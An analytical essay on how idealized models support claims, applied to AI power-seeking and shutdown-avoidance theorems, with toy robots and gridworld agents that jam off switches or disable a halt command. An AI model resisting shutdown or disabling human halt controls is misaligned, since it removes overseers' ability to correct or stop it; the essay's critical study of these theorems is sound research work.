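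Engineers can test a scale model of an airplane in a wind tunnel and draw conclusions about the real one because the two have the same proportions. Many models in economics and biology do not match anything real in this way. Grüne-Yanoff argues in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* that people can still learn from them, a position he first took in 2009. He called them minimal models. Under his strict definition, which Casini quotes in *Not-so-minimal Models*, they "lack any similarity, isomorphism or resemblance relation to the world". They also need not obey natural laws, and they do not isolate any real cause.

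According to Grüne-Yanoff, we learn from a model when it gives us good reason to become more or less confident in a hypothesis about the world. A minimal model can do this when the hypothesis is that something is impossible or necessary. Suppose a city official believes that segregation can't happen without racist preferences. Schelling's checkerboard model describes a way it could happen among people who only want to avoid being in the minority. The official should become less confident in that belief, and may decide that a campaign against prejudice won't be enough. On this view, the model doesn't have to resemble the official's city, because the belief was about what is possible in any city.

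Another of his cases is Robert Trivers's 1971 model of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish that could eat them afterwards. Trivers listed conditions under which natural selection would favor letting the cleaner go, such as when new cleaners are hard to find and the larger fish can find the old one again. He did not know whether real reefs met all of these conditions. But anyone who had thought natural selection could not explain the behavior now had a reason to reconsider, and marine biologists knew which conditions to look for.

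A model can also support a belief that something is impossible, though less firmly. Robert Axtell and colleagues simulated the historical population of a valley in the American Southwest, using soil and weather data and many different rules for when households would split up or leave. None of the rules reproduced the final exodus, in which everyone left. Grüne-Yanoff takes this as a reason to think that harvests alone did not empty the valley and that social or cultural influences played a part. That seems fair, but even after many failed runs the researchers may have missed a rule that works, whereas one successful run is enough to show that a process can produce an outcome.

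### Fumagalli's objection

In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli defends an objection he first raised in 2015, that we learn only about the model itself unless it has some tie to a target. Schelling's board shows that counters separate under Schelling's rules. To conclude anything about what could happen in a city, we need a reason to think that a city could work like the board, and a model that by definition has nothing in common with cities can't supply that reason.

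Grüne-Yanoff and Ylwa Sjölin Wirling have replied that the dispute disappears once people separate epistemic from objective possibility. In 2013, Grüne-Yanoff said that he mostly had epistemic possibility in mind. On that reading, the model helps people see what follows from what they already know, and someone with unlimited powers of reasoning would not need it. But this version of the argument shows less. If, for all we know, a city could segregate without racism, then nobody has established that racism is necessary, but it might still be. Fumagalli's objection is about claims of objective possibility, which he maintains a minimal model cannot justify on its own.

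It is also doubtful that the famous examples were ever minimal in the strict sense. As Grüne-Yanoff notes, Schelling supported one of his assumptions, the wish not to be in the minority, with examples from restaurants, clubs and classrooms. By 2013, Grüne-Yanoff was defending models that lack an *established* link to real targets. This is a weaker condition than having no link, because a link that nobody has established may still exist. Fumagalli accepts that highly idealized models can give people knowledge of what is possible or necessary (modal knowledge), and recommends giving up the strictest definitions of a minimal model. The two sides now seem to disagree about few actual models.

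Researchers often build exploratory models to find out what could exist, before they have any particular real system in mind. *Modeling the Possible*, by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, describes the philosopher Michela Massimi's argument that such models can give knowledge of objective possibilities if physical laws limit what the modeler imagines. In alignment, facts about how training works could play a similar role, but few of them appear in a theorem that starts with an agent already following its optimal policy.

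The best reply to Fumagalli applies only when the model is itself one of the things the belief is about. Schlimm (2008), in *Learning from the existence of models*, discusses machines and simulations from the history of psychology that showed a hypothesis to be viable after people had ruled it out by reasoning alone. A small machine that learns refutes the claim that no mechanism could learn without a vital force, even if its insides look nothing like a brain.

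An existence result can refute a claim of the form "all agents of kind K are safe" in the same way, depending on K. If K is "agents that maximize discounted reward in a Markov decision process", an unsafe agent in a theorem belongs to K and refutes the claim, whether or not it resembles anything else. If K is "chatbots that companies sell", the agent does not belong to K, and Fumagalli's objection still applies.

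Many people make claims about "intelligent machines" or "capable systems" without saying whether mathematical agents count. But they usually give an argument, and a model can test whether the argument works.

### Proof-of-concept models

Evolutionary biologists call models that do this job proof-of-concept models (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014, *Not Just a Theory*). A theorist writes the assumptions of a verbal argument as mathematics, works out what follows, and compares the result with the argument's prediction. If the two differ, the argument was flawed. The model is already a test of the argument, though people often ask theorists how they plan to test the model. Only data can show which assumptions commonly hold in nature.

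For example, many biologists thought that sex is so common because shuffling genes increases variation, which helps a population adapt. Simple models showed that sex need not increase variation. Suppose organisms have one copy of each of two genes that affect size, and each gene has a version that adds a centimeter and a version that adds nothing. At first, half the population has both versions that add a centimeter and half has neither, so the added sizes are 2 and 0. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. If the organisms mate at random, all four combinations eventually become equally common. The added size is then 2 for a quarter of the organisms, 1 for half and 0 for a quarter, so the variance has fallen to 0.5.

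A different starting population gives the opposite result. If half the organisms start with only the first of the two versions that add a centimeter, and half with only the second, they are all the same size, and sex raises the variance in size from 0 to 0.5. But this extra variation is harmful if medium-sized organisms survive best. The verbal argument therefore needs further assumptions about the starting population and which sizes survive best.

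A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Biologists long assumed that animals that stayed near their birthplace would evolve to help their neighbors indiscriminately, because those neighbors would be relatives. In a simple model by Peter Taylor, competition with relatives exactly canceled the benefit of living near them. Staying near home can still favor helping, but only with further assumptions, for instance about when the young leave.

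Research on stalk-eyed flies shows how a failed argument can lead to a better one. Some males carry an X chromosome that makes them father fewer sons. Researchers proposed that females prefer males with long eyestalks because long stalks indicate a Y chromosome that resists this effect. A model showed that females with this preference would do worse than those without it, so the preference would not evolve. It could evolve if long stalks instead indicated an X chromosome that lacks the effect, and if the genes for stalk length and for the effect were close together. Researchers later found an inversion, a reversed stretch of chromosome, that keeps these genes together.

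Servedio and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into three overlapping groups. Critical assumptions are part of the verbal argument, and a model that represents them incorrectly tests a different argument. The theorist may want to vary exploratory assumptions, such as whether a gene is on a sex chromosome. Logistical assumptions, such as an infinitely large population, keep the mathematics manageable, and the theorist should check that they don't change the result. A reader who objects to a theorem because "real agents aren't like that" should say which group the unrealistic assumption belongs to.

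### Batterman and Rice's minimal models

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice used the term "minimal model" differently in 2014. We can learn about real systems from their models because different systems can share a behavior that does not depend on their details.

Fluids such as water and carbon dioxide have a critical temperature, T_c, at which liquid and vapor become indistinguishable. At a temperature T just below T_c, the difference between their densities is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. The exponent β is about 0.33 for all these fluids. It is about the same for some magnets, with magnetization in place of the density difference, and for a grid of cells that are each either full or empty. Physicists explain the agreement with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly replaces small clusters of particles with averages and tracks what remains. Most differences between the systems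 disappear in the process. As Knuuttila and colleagues summarize the argument, a model like the grid is a caricature of actual systems but can still help explain them.

This is much more than Grüne-Yanoff asks of a minimal model. The grid of cells is informative about water because physicists have shown that the details it leaves out don't affect the exponent. To make a similar claim for a three-state robot, someone would have to show that resistance to shutdown stays the same across different networks, training methods and tasks, and the model's simplicity alone is no evidence of that.

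### A claim about survival drives

Someone might say that a capable system would have no reason to resist shutdown unless it were given a survival drive. To check whether a theorem refutes this, a reader can state the claim precisely, then check that people held it and that the theorem's model falls within the claim's scope.

Stated in full, the claim is that *no* capable system without a survival drive has a reason to resist shutdown, so one counterexample would refute it. If the speaker meant that *few* such systems have a reason, a single example wouldn't be enough. The counterexample must also be possible in the sense the claim is about. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, points out that when physicists say nothing with mass can travel faster than light, they mean under the actual laws of nature, so replying that it could happen under different laws doesn't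 refute them.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, presents a view close to this one. It argues that AI never had to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Because the article is about domination, a theorem about off switches affects its argument only if Zador and LeCun would have said the same about shutdown.

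The three-state warehouse robot is a poor test of the claim. It earned a reward for every step it kept running, and a critic could reasonably call that a survival drive. A better test is a robot that earns 5 for delivering a parcel and nothing for running. When a person tells it to stop, it can comply and earn 0, or it can jam the switch at a cost of 2 and deliver the parcel one step later. After the delivery, each further step with the motor on costs 1, so the robot switches itself off. Jamming the switch earns

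−2 + 5γ,

which is 2.5 when γ = 0.9. The optimal policy is to jam the switch, deliver the parcel and shut down. This robot gains nothing from staying on as such, and it ends up off whatever it does. It resists only because stopping now would prevent the delivery.

The critical assumptions are that the robot chooses its best policy and that its only positive reward is for the parcel. The discount factor and the penalty for jamming are exploratory assumptions. If the penalty were 5 instead of 2, the robot would comply. The tiny number of states is a logistical assumption.

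A defender of the claim could say that having the goal of delivering a parcel counts as a survival drive. That would rescue the claim but make it much less reassuring, since almost any useful robot has a task to finish. Or the defender could say the claim was only about systems that companies have trained. The parcel robot is not one of those, so this narrower claim would need evidence from trained systems.

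### Claims that nobody held

Suppose a theorist proves that an agent will jam its off switch if it gets a large reward for jamming it. The proof may be correct, but nobody doubted its conclusion, so nobody has a belief to revise. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that his account does not justify models of possibilities that everybody already believes in. Such a result can still be useful for its method, or because it gives an exact threshold, but it shouldn't make anyone more worried about AI.

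Authors can make a result look more important by attributing an extreme view to unnamed opponents. Even the standard example, Schelling's checkerboard model, needs care. Grüne-Yanoff writes that before Schelling, people widely believed racist preferences were a necessary cause of segregation, but he cites nobody who said so. Schelling mentioned the separation of rich from poor, which could segregate a city if incomes differed by race, even if nobody minded who their neighbors were. It is more plausible that people believed those free to live where they like will separate sharply only if they want to, which the checkerboard model also refutes.

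The history is clearer in finance. Casini describes a standard theory in which prices leave their proper level only when news arrives from outside the market. Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated traders who switch between judging what an asset is worth and following the crowd. Prices went through calm and turbulent periods even though the random changes in the asset's underlying value did not. Turbulence came when crowd-followers exceeded a critical share of the market. The model refutes the belief that turbulence can come only from news, whether or not it also helps explain real markets, as Casini argues it does. It does not refute the theory's conclusion about perfectly rational traders, because the simulated traders are not perfectly rational.

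## Deciding what connects an idealized model to real systems

A reader needs a reason to think that commercial AI systems work like the idealized agent in a theorem before using the theorem against a claim about those systems. Philosophers of science have offered three main accounts of what that reason could be, and these accounts can lead to different conclusions about a very small model.

A gridworld is a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. In this one, the agent starts at S and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, G.

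```
  L
S . . P . . G
```

At the post, P, there is a chance p that a person halts the agent for good, and then it earns nothing. If the agent first steps up to the lever, L, the post stops working, but the trip takes eight steps instead of six. With a discount factor of γ, the direct route is worth (1 − p)γ⁶ and the detour is worth γ⁸, so the detour is better whenever

γ² > 1 − p.

With γ = 0.9, this means whenever the chance of a halt is above 19 percent.

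Suppose a company uses rewards to train an AI agent for long programming jobs, and its staff can halt the agent partway through. Someone who has studied the grid predicts that the programming agent will learn to disable the halt command.

The proof covers only a row of seven squares with a lever beside it. If the prediction included all of those conditions, it would no longer be about the programming agent. Sugden makes the same point about Schelling's model, where the claim with every condition written in is "not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem". Without the conditions, the prediction needs an inductive step from the proven case to others that may differ from it. Explaining something the agent had already done would need the same step.

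### Credible worlds

Sugden starts from ordinary induction. Someone who has seen segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland too, assuming that similar forces are at work in all these cities. He argues that an imaginary city can support the same inference if it could have been real. On this view, a model is a parallel world rather than a simplified copy of ours, and people judge it much as they judge a realistic novel. If the plot needs a middle-aged Englishman, readers accept that the author named him Frank, made him 48 and had him live in Ipswich. But they would object to a hero named Duck Bill Platypus or one who acts out of character.

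In economics, a model's agents might act out of character by calculating perfectly in one part of the model and following crude rules of thumb in another. Sugden suspects that a modeler who mixes assumptions this way chose them to get a particular result. The assumptions should also fit what people know about causes in the real world, although they need not describe any particular place.

An alignment model therefore needs a believable training story, and the grid has one. The company rewards finished jobs but not halted ones. In a few of many thousands of practice runs, the agent happens to change the setting that lets staff halt it. Those runs succeed more often, so training makes the change more common. Software trained by reward could plausibly develop this way, so the grid meets Sugden's standard and gives the prediction some support.

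Sugden gains some confidence in a result when it is robust, meaning that it survives changes to the model, such as replacing a board of squares with one of triangles. But he thinks robustness can't be enough, because testing it only compares models with other models. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, reply that he takes the idea of a model as a stand-in world too literally. For them, modeling is inference from assumptions to conclusions, and checking robustness tests how reliable that inference is. If the lever result held on a hundred different boards, a reader could stop worrying about the shape of the board, but all hundred models might still share a false assumption about training.

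Sjölin Wirling's more basic objection is that an impossible story can be credible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, some people foresee crimes, which would require effects that come before their causes. In an early science-fiction story, a huge generator disturbs the ether, a substance physicists once thought filled space. Both stories are coherent. A reader who had not heard that physicists had given up on the ether would have had no reason to doubt the second story and could have formed a false belief about what is possible.

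Defenders of credible worlds could require models to be credible in a stricter sense than novels, but then the comparison with novels would no longer explain what credibility is or why anyone should be good at recognizing it. They could instead trust only judges with the right background knowledge, but as Sjölin Wirling points out, they would then have to explain what that knowledge is and how people get it. Knowing the laws of nature is not enough, because Schelling's model was meant to show more than that physics allows segregation among people with mild preferences. An established theory of the subject is too much to ask, because many toy models are useful precisely where no such theory exists.

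This is a serious problem for alignment, where many people get their sense of what a robot would do from fiction. The training story for the grid sounds credible to someone who knows roughly how rewards work, but an engineer who knows how the company handles halted runs might find it absurd.

Sjölin Wirling's later paper, *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, relies less on imagination. It treats models as counterparts that resemble real targets in relevant ways, and starts from what experience shows about the model itself. Someone could train a small program on the grid and watch whether it goes to the lever. If it did, that would be a fact about a real program, and the remaining question would be whether the programming agent is similar enough to it.

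### Isolation

Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World*, compares models to laboratory experiments. Both shut out disturbances, but experimenters do it physically and modelers do it by assumption. For example, an astronomer can study the pull between the sun and one planet by assuming that the other planets exert no pull. The assumption is false, but it does no harm if the sun's pull works the same way when the other planets exert theirs.

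Sugden doubted that Schelling had isolated anything, since nobody could turn a real city such as Norwich into a checkerboard by sealing off parts of it. Mäki replies that the finished model achieves the isolation, however the modeler arrived at it. A chemist may purify a substance by adding something to it. Similarly, a modeler assumes that people in a market know everything in order to leave the search for information out of the model, even though the assumption seems to give them superhuman minds. The grid agent's perfect knowledge of its board has the same purpose. Mäki sees no real conflict with Sugden, because a modeler can isolate a cause by constructing an imaginary world.

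We can learn about other situations from a cause studied in isolation if the cause has what the philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls a capacity, roughly a stable power to contribute to an outcome. For example, the Earth still pulls on a book when a table holds the book up. In physics, the contributions of different forces add up. John Stuart Mill thought that social causes combine in the same way because societies consist of individuals. Sugden points out that this doesn't follow, since a cause could affect the same individuals differently in different circumstances.

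Cartwright (2007) argues in *The vanity of rigour in economics* that nobody should criticize Galileo for rolling balls down an unusually smooth plane, and that economists deserve the same tolerance when their unrealistic assumptions work like the smooth plane. But other unrealistic assumptions can be very misleading, and economists may find them hard to avoid.

Cartwright (2002), in *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, discusses a model of unemployment that Christopher Pissarides published in 1992. People lose skills while they are out of work, so employers create fewer jobs, which keeps unemployment high. In the model, every worker spends two periods in the job market, and half of the workers are in their first. First-period workers produce 2, as do older workers who had a job in the previous period. Older workers who did not have one produce 2y, where y is below 1 if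 they have lost skills. If a share f of the older workers had a job, the average worker produces

½ × 2 + ½ × [2f + 2y(1 − f)] = 1 + y + (1 − y)f.

With y = 0.5, the average is 1.95 when f is 0.9 but only 1.75 when f is 0.5, so a bad period makes hiring less attractive in the next one. If nobody loses skills, y is 1 and f drops out of the formula.

Cartwright lists 16 assumptions behind the simplest version of this model. For example, every job lasts exactly one period, both generations are the same size, and unemployed people have no income. Physicists can deduce a great deal from an abstract concept such as force because it has exact relations to other concepts. Everyday concepts such as skill and unemployment have few exact relations, so economists have to get their exact results from the structure of the model. The results may hold only for that structure, in which case the model has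 not isolated a cause that works the same way elsewhere.

This criticism seems right about the exact size of the effect. The direction seems more robust, since a less skilled workforce would probably discourage hiring under many other arrangements, but Pissarides's derivation does not show that. Cartwright raised a similar doubt about Schelling's model, citing agents in Pancs and Vriend's work whose segregation depends on the shape of the board. Sugden replied in 2009 that those agents have quite different preferences from Schelling's agents, so they do not cast doubt on Schelling's conclusions.

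On the isolation account, an alignment model needs to identify a tendency that persists when the factors it omits are added back. In the grid, the tendency is that a higher chance of a halt makes the agent favor the lever more. Suppose the company adds a penalty for touching the halt command, which lowers the detour's value by 0.3 as measured at the start of the trip. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the direct route is worth 0.27 and the detour is worth 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13, so the agent doesn't pull the lever. The tendency persists, because a higher chance of a halt still lowers the value of the direct route. Once p passes about 75 percent, the agent pulls the lever despite the penalty.

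Suppose instead that there is no penalty, but the company deletes the records of halted runs and trains the agent only on the rest. In the remaining records, the direct route always earns γ⁶ = 0.53 and the detour always earns γ⁸ = 0.43. The chance of a halt no longer affects the comparison, so the tendency disappears. By this standard, the grid supports the prediction at most for companies that count a halted run as a failure.

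Cartwright gives a comparable example from development economics. Some economists tried to estimate a single effect of social spending on living standards across all developing countries. She objects that these countries have different social and economic structures, so there may be no single effect to estimate. Two companies' training methods could differ in the same way.

### Surrogate reasoning

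In 1991, the philosopher Chris Swoyer wrote about "surrogative reasoning", which means reasoning about one thing to draw conclusions about another. Suárez, in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, gives two conditions a scientific model must meet to represent a target. People must use the model to direct attention to the target, and the model must allow competent, informed people to draw specific conclusions about the target.

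In his example, two pens stand for ships and a sheet of paper stands for the sea. Someone can move the pens around and infer that the ships could cross paths or collide. Anyone could instead let the paper stand for the ships and the pens for the sea, but that would be much less informative.

Suárez cites R.I.G. Hughes, who divided the use of a model into three steps: saying what its parts stand for, working out what happens in the model, and translating the result back into a claim about the target. In a later book, *Inference and Representation*, Suárez distinguishes "vertical" rules, for reasoning within a model, from "horizontal" rules, for reasoning from the model to its target. The algebra for the grid uses only vertical rules. A conclusion about the programming agent also requires an explicit mapping from the grid's states and rewards to features of the trained network.

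| In the grid | In the programming agent |
|---|---|
| The square the agent is on | The code and messages the agent has in front of it |
| The lever | A setting that disables the halt command |
| The reward of 1 at the goal | A score for passing the final tests, which exists in training but perhaps not when customers use the agent |
| The discount factor, γ | A number in the training program, if the company uses one, with no known counterpart in the trained network |
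| Choosing the route with the highest value | Unknown until someone studies what the network has learned |

The first two rows are easy to fill in, but the argument about the lever depends on the other three. That argument assumes an agent that compares discounted rewards, which a network trained with rewards may not do. By this standard, the grid does not yet support the prediction. It may still support a weaker claim about the training program, which does contain scores and perhaps a discount factor.

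Critics of surrogate reasoning complain that it describes how people use models but not when the models are right. Even a complete table would not show that conclusions about the programming agent were true. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats the table as evidence. But Suárez left accuracy out on purpose, because an inaccurate model can still represent something, just as a map with a street in the wrong place is still a map of the town. The table is useful because researchers can check each row separately. For instance, they could search the network for anything that tracks its expected score, and repeated failures to find it would count against the last row.

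### Choosing a standard

The three accounts led to different verdicts on the same grid because they suit claims of different strength. A credible training story somewhat supports the claim that a programming agent *could* learn to disable its halt command, if the people judging the story know how training works. A tendency that persists when other factors are added back supports a claim about what halts do under many training methods. Explaining why one particular network disabled the command requires the mapping and evidence that each row is correct.

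Some papers make none of these claims. Mäki calls a model a surrogate if people study it to learn about a target, and a substitute if they study it without concern for its connection to one. The same grid could be either. A reader can find out which by looking at the modeler's remarks about what the model is for and which features of the target it should resemble, which Mäki calls the commentary. If a paper mentions real systems only in its first paragraph, its model is probably a substitute, at least until someone else supplies the commentary.

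### Felicitous falsehoods

People who decide whether to release an AI system also rely on idealizations, often without saying so. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that decision makers should identify and justify these idealizations. It uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for an idealization that is not literally true but is "true enough" to reveal an important structure or risk. The paper distinguishes this deliberate inaccuracy, which has to improve understanding, from a useful assumption, which people accept for the sake of argument and which may turn out to be true.

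The justification belongs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", reasons that could overturn a claim. The decision-maker should also be able to spot felicitous falsehoods that the argument relies on too heavily.

Barrett and colleagues applied this to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe, and proposes an international treaty to prevent it. One of the idealized claims they examined is that AIs trained with reinforcement learning "should be modelled as having the goal of power-seeking". They classified it as a felicitous falsehood without a defeater, because theory and experiments support the idea that rewarding AIs for completing goals leads them to learn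 to seek power as a means.

This verdict seems too quick. They did attach a possible defeater to another claim, that AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data. Their reason was that the trend may not continue. Their evidence for the book's argument includes experiments in which small agents learned the wrong goals, and they note that researchers dispute whether this result extends to large language models. A similar doubt applies to power-seeking. The reason they give for their verdict also suggests that the claim is roughly true, not that its inaccuracy improves understanding, so "useful assumption" may be the better label by their own definitions.

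The claim also covers every AI trained with reinforcement learning, including a program trained on the grid. If that program learned the best route with γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of a halt, it would ignore the lever. A felicitous falsehood can have exceptions like this, but whether it is true enough depends on the decision. A company planning its security loses little by assuming that its programming agent might seek power. In the trial, the decision was whether governments should sign a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. According to Barrett and colleagues, a mistaken refusal to sign could lead to human extinction, while signing unnecessarily could mean losing AI's economic, scientific and medical benefits. For that decision, governments would need to know which training methods produce power-seeking and how strong it is.

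## Reading power-seeking theorems: what "most reward functions" means

Several theorems on power-seeking conclude that "most reward functions" give an agent a reason to seek power. Here "most" means most of the possible ways to assign a given set of rewards to a set of states. That count does not depend on how anyone trains an agent, so it does not show how common power-seeking is among trained agents.

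In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents would probably try to stay in existence and acquire resources, among other things, because these help with many different goals. Critics, including Zador and LeCun, thought such worries came from attributing human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with theorems about Markov decision processes. Most later theorems on the subject build on this paper.

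### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for state s, and V*(s) is the expected discounted total reward that an optimal policy earns from s onward. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can't affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

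Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off collects the same reward forever, so Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can choose between two states and stay in the better one collects the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a function that rewards nothing but being off, Off has the most power of any state. Turner and colleagues count permutations, the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, so that their results don't depend on one choice of reward functions. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many permutations support it as contradict it.

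Turner and colleagues proved two main results in this sense. States with more options have more power for most reward functions, and actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. State A has more options than state B if the futures an agent can reach from A include a copy of the futures it can reach from B, after some states swap labels. Because shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one future, they conclude that agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid it.

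### Six ways to assign three rewards

A warehouse robot receives an order to stop. It can comply and go to Off, or refuse and go to Sorting or Packing. It then stays in that state. The three states give rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step, in some order. The robot reaches whichever state it chooses in one step, so the discount factor doesn't affect which choice is best.

| Off | Sorting | Packing | Best choice |
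|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Comply |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Comply |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Refuse |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Refuse |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Refuse |

The robot refuses under four of the six assignments and complies in the two rows where Off has the 3. Swapping the rewards of Off and Sorting in those two rows produces two rows in which the robot refuses. Swapping Off with Packing produces two more, so the robot refuses in at least twice as many rows as it complies in. With n working states instead of two, the robot refuses under n/(n + 1) of the assignments, which is 99 percent when n is 99.

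Now suppose a company's training gives Off the highest reward 95 percent of the time. Each of the first two rows has a probability of 47.5 percent, and each of the other four 1.25 percent. The theorem still holds, because the robot still refuses in four of the six rows, but only 5 percent of the company's robots refuse.

Turner and colleagues also state their results for probability distributions over reward functions, but this does not help, because they count permutations of the distribution too. Relabeling the states turns the company's training process into two others. One gives Sorting the highest reward 95 percent of the time, and the other does the same for Packing. Under either of these, 97.5 percent of robots would refuse. So two of the three processes favor refusing, as the theorem requires, but the company uses the one that doesn't.

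Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that "most" gives every permutation equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Agents that are not optimal

Training rarely finds an optimal policy, so a theorem about optimal policies may not apply to trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure that depends on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, is retargetable if rearranging the setting can turn any choice of one kind into a choice of another kind. The paper proves that if n rearrangements do this without overlapping, at least n times as many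 settings lead to the second kind of choice as to the first. In its smallest example, Pac-Man can be caught by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the count is the same as for the warehouse robot.

The setting does not have to involve rewards. In another of their examples, the agent reads a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1, and survives otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to survival, but if somebody always sets the number to 1, the agent always dies. The theorem does not apply to an agent that makes the same choice whatever the setting, such as a robot that always obeys a stop order regardless of its rewards.

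The result also depends on what the setting assigns rewards to. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose only climbing down avoids death. If the setting assigns a reward to each action, one of the other four actions is best under four-fifths of the permutations, so the player dies under most settings. If it assigns a reward to each final outcome, the player survives under most settings, because surviving makes far more outcomes reachable. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargeting over outcomes more useful and more worrying than retargeting over actions. They speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable in this way, because they can find more of the outcomes.

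Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorem to trained agents. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behavior during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end fit the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

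Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so rearranging those rewards always gives another goal compatible with its training. If the agent can reach n states that it could revisit indefinitely, and the discount factor is high enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. For a robot in a new warehouse with nine such states, this is at least 90 percent.

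To get from this share to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They give no evidence that training works this way, and they list the assumption among those they would like future work to relax. They also assume that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training, and that being shut down in the new situation counts as a new state. Under these assumptions, a robot that shut down on request ten thousand times in its old warehouse has learned nothing about shutdown in the new one. If the robot did generalize from that practice, it would probably comply more often than the theorem suggests.

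### Loops, chance and detours

The warehouse robot could stay in Sorting or Packing forever. Suppose instead that it must alternate between them if it refuses, and that it maximizes its long-run average reward. Refusing then earns the average of the Sorting and Packing rewards.

If the three rewards are 10, 9 and 1, the robot complies when Off is worth 10 or 9, because refusing would earn only 5 or 5.5, so it complies under four of the six assignments. If the rewards are 10, 2 and 1, it complies only when Off is worth 10, so it refuses under four of the six. Whether the robot complies under most assignments depends on the numbers, so no theorem about most permutations can hold for it. The shutdown result of Turner and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring at least one other state where the agent can stay forever.

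Chance can have the same effect. If refusing sends the robot permanently to Sorting or Packing with equal probability, its expected reward is again the average of the two. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their symmetry condition hard to meet, and that the symmetries needed for their results at every discount factor are hard to satisfy.

A small amount of randomness probably weakens the result less. Suppose the robot reaches the working state it chose nine times out of ten and the other working state one time in ten. With rewards of 10, 9 and 1, choosing the better working state has an expected reward of 9.1 when Off is worth 9, so the robot again refuses under four of the six assignments. The majority changes only if the two highest rewards are very close, such as 10 and 9.5.

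Even when the count is right, the most powerful option may not be the best one. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a correction to an earlier account of the theorems, describes a student who can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school gives more power because the student can still go to college afterwards, which keeps all three careers open. But if every ranking of the careers is equally likely, two-thirds of students most want a college career and should go straight to college. Turner and colleagues include an environment with this structure in an appendix, where the more powerful option has a power of 3/4 and the other 2/3, but the more powerful one is best only a third of the time.

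### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to state the convergence thesis without assuming that agents collect rewards over time. His agents make a series of choices that end in one of finitely many outcomes. Each agent assigns a utility to every outcome and maximizes expected utility. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes.

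Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with three conditions: permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. He calls convergence weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

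| Position A gives more power than position B in this sense if... | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|
| **Inclusion:** A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | Strict |
| **Interiority:** B's lotteries all lie inside A's range and not on its edge, so A can improve on them in every direction | Absolute |
| **Permuted inclusion:** A offers a copy of B's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and others | Weak |
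| **Permuted interiority:** such a copy lies inside A's range and not on its edge | Strict |

An example shows why permuted inclusion gives only weak convergence. One position offers a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The other offers a choice of two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second position has an extra lottery, but only the half of agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1 choose that position.

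In the example of the six assignments, refusing gives the robot more power only by permuted inclusion, because a robot that refuses can't reach Off. If it could refuse now and still switch itself off later without penalty, this would be inclusion, and no robot would do worse by refusing, whatever its goals. Tarsney's agents choose at random between equally good options, so half of the robots that like Off best would refuse. Together with the 5 percent that prefer to work, that makes 52.5 percent of the company's robots. But if refusing carried even a small penalty, all the robots that like Off best would comply, and no more than 5 percent would refuse.

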